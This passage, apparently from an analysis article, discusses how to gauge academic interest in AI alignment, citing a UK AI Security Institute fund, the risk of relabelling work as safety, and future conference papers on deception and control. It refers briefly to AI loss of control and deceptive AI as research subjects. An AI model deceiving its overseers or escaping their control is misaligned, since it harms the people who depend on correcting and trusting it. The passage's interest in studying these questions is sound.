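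The most informative grants would be those from bodies that fund all of science. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, which helps academics but reflects the government's priorities more than theirs. Researchers may also relabel existing work as safety when there is money for it, so counting papers with "safety" in the title will be a weak measure. Repeating Silva's count of topics would be better. If universities have begun to take loss of control seriously, the 2027 conferences should include far more than a handful of papers on deception and control.
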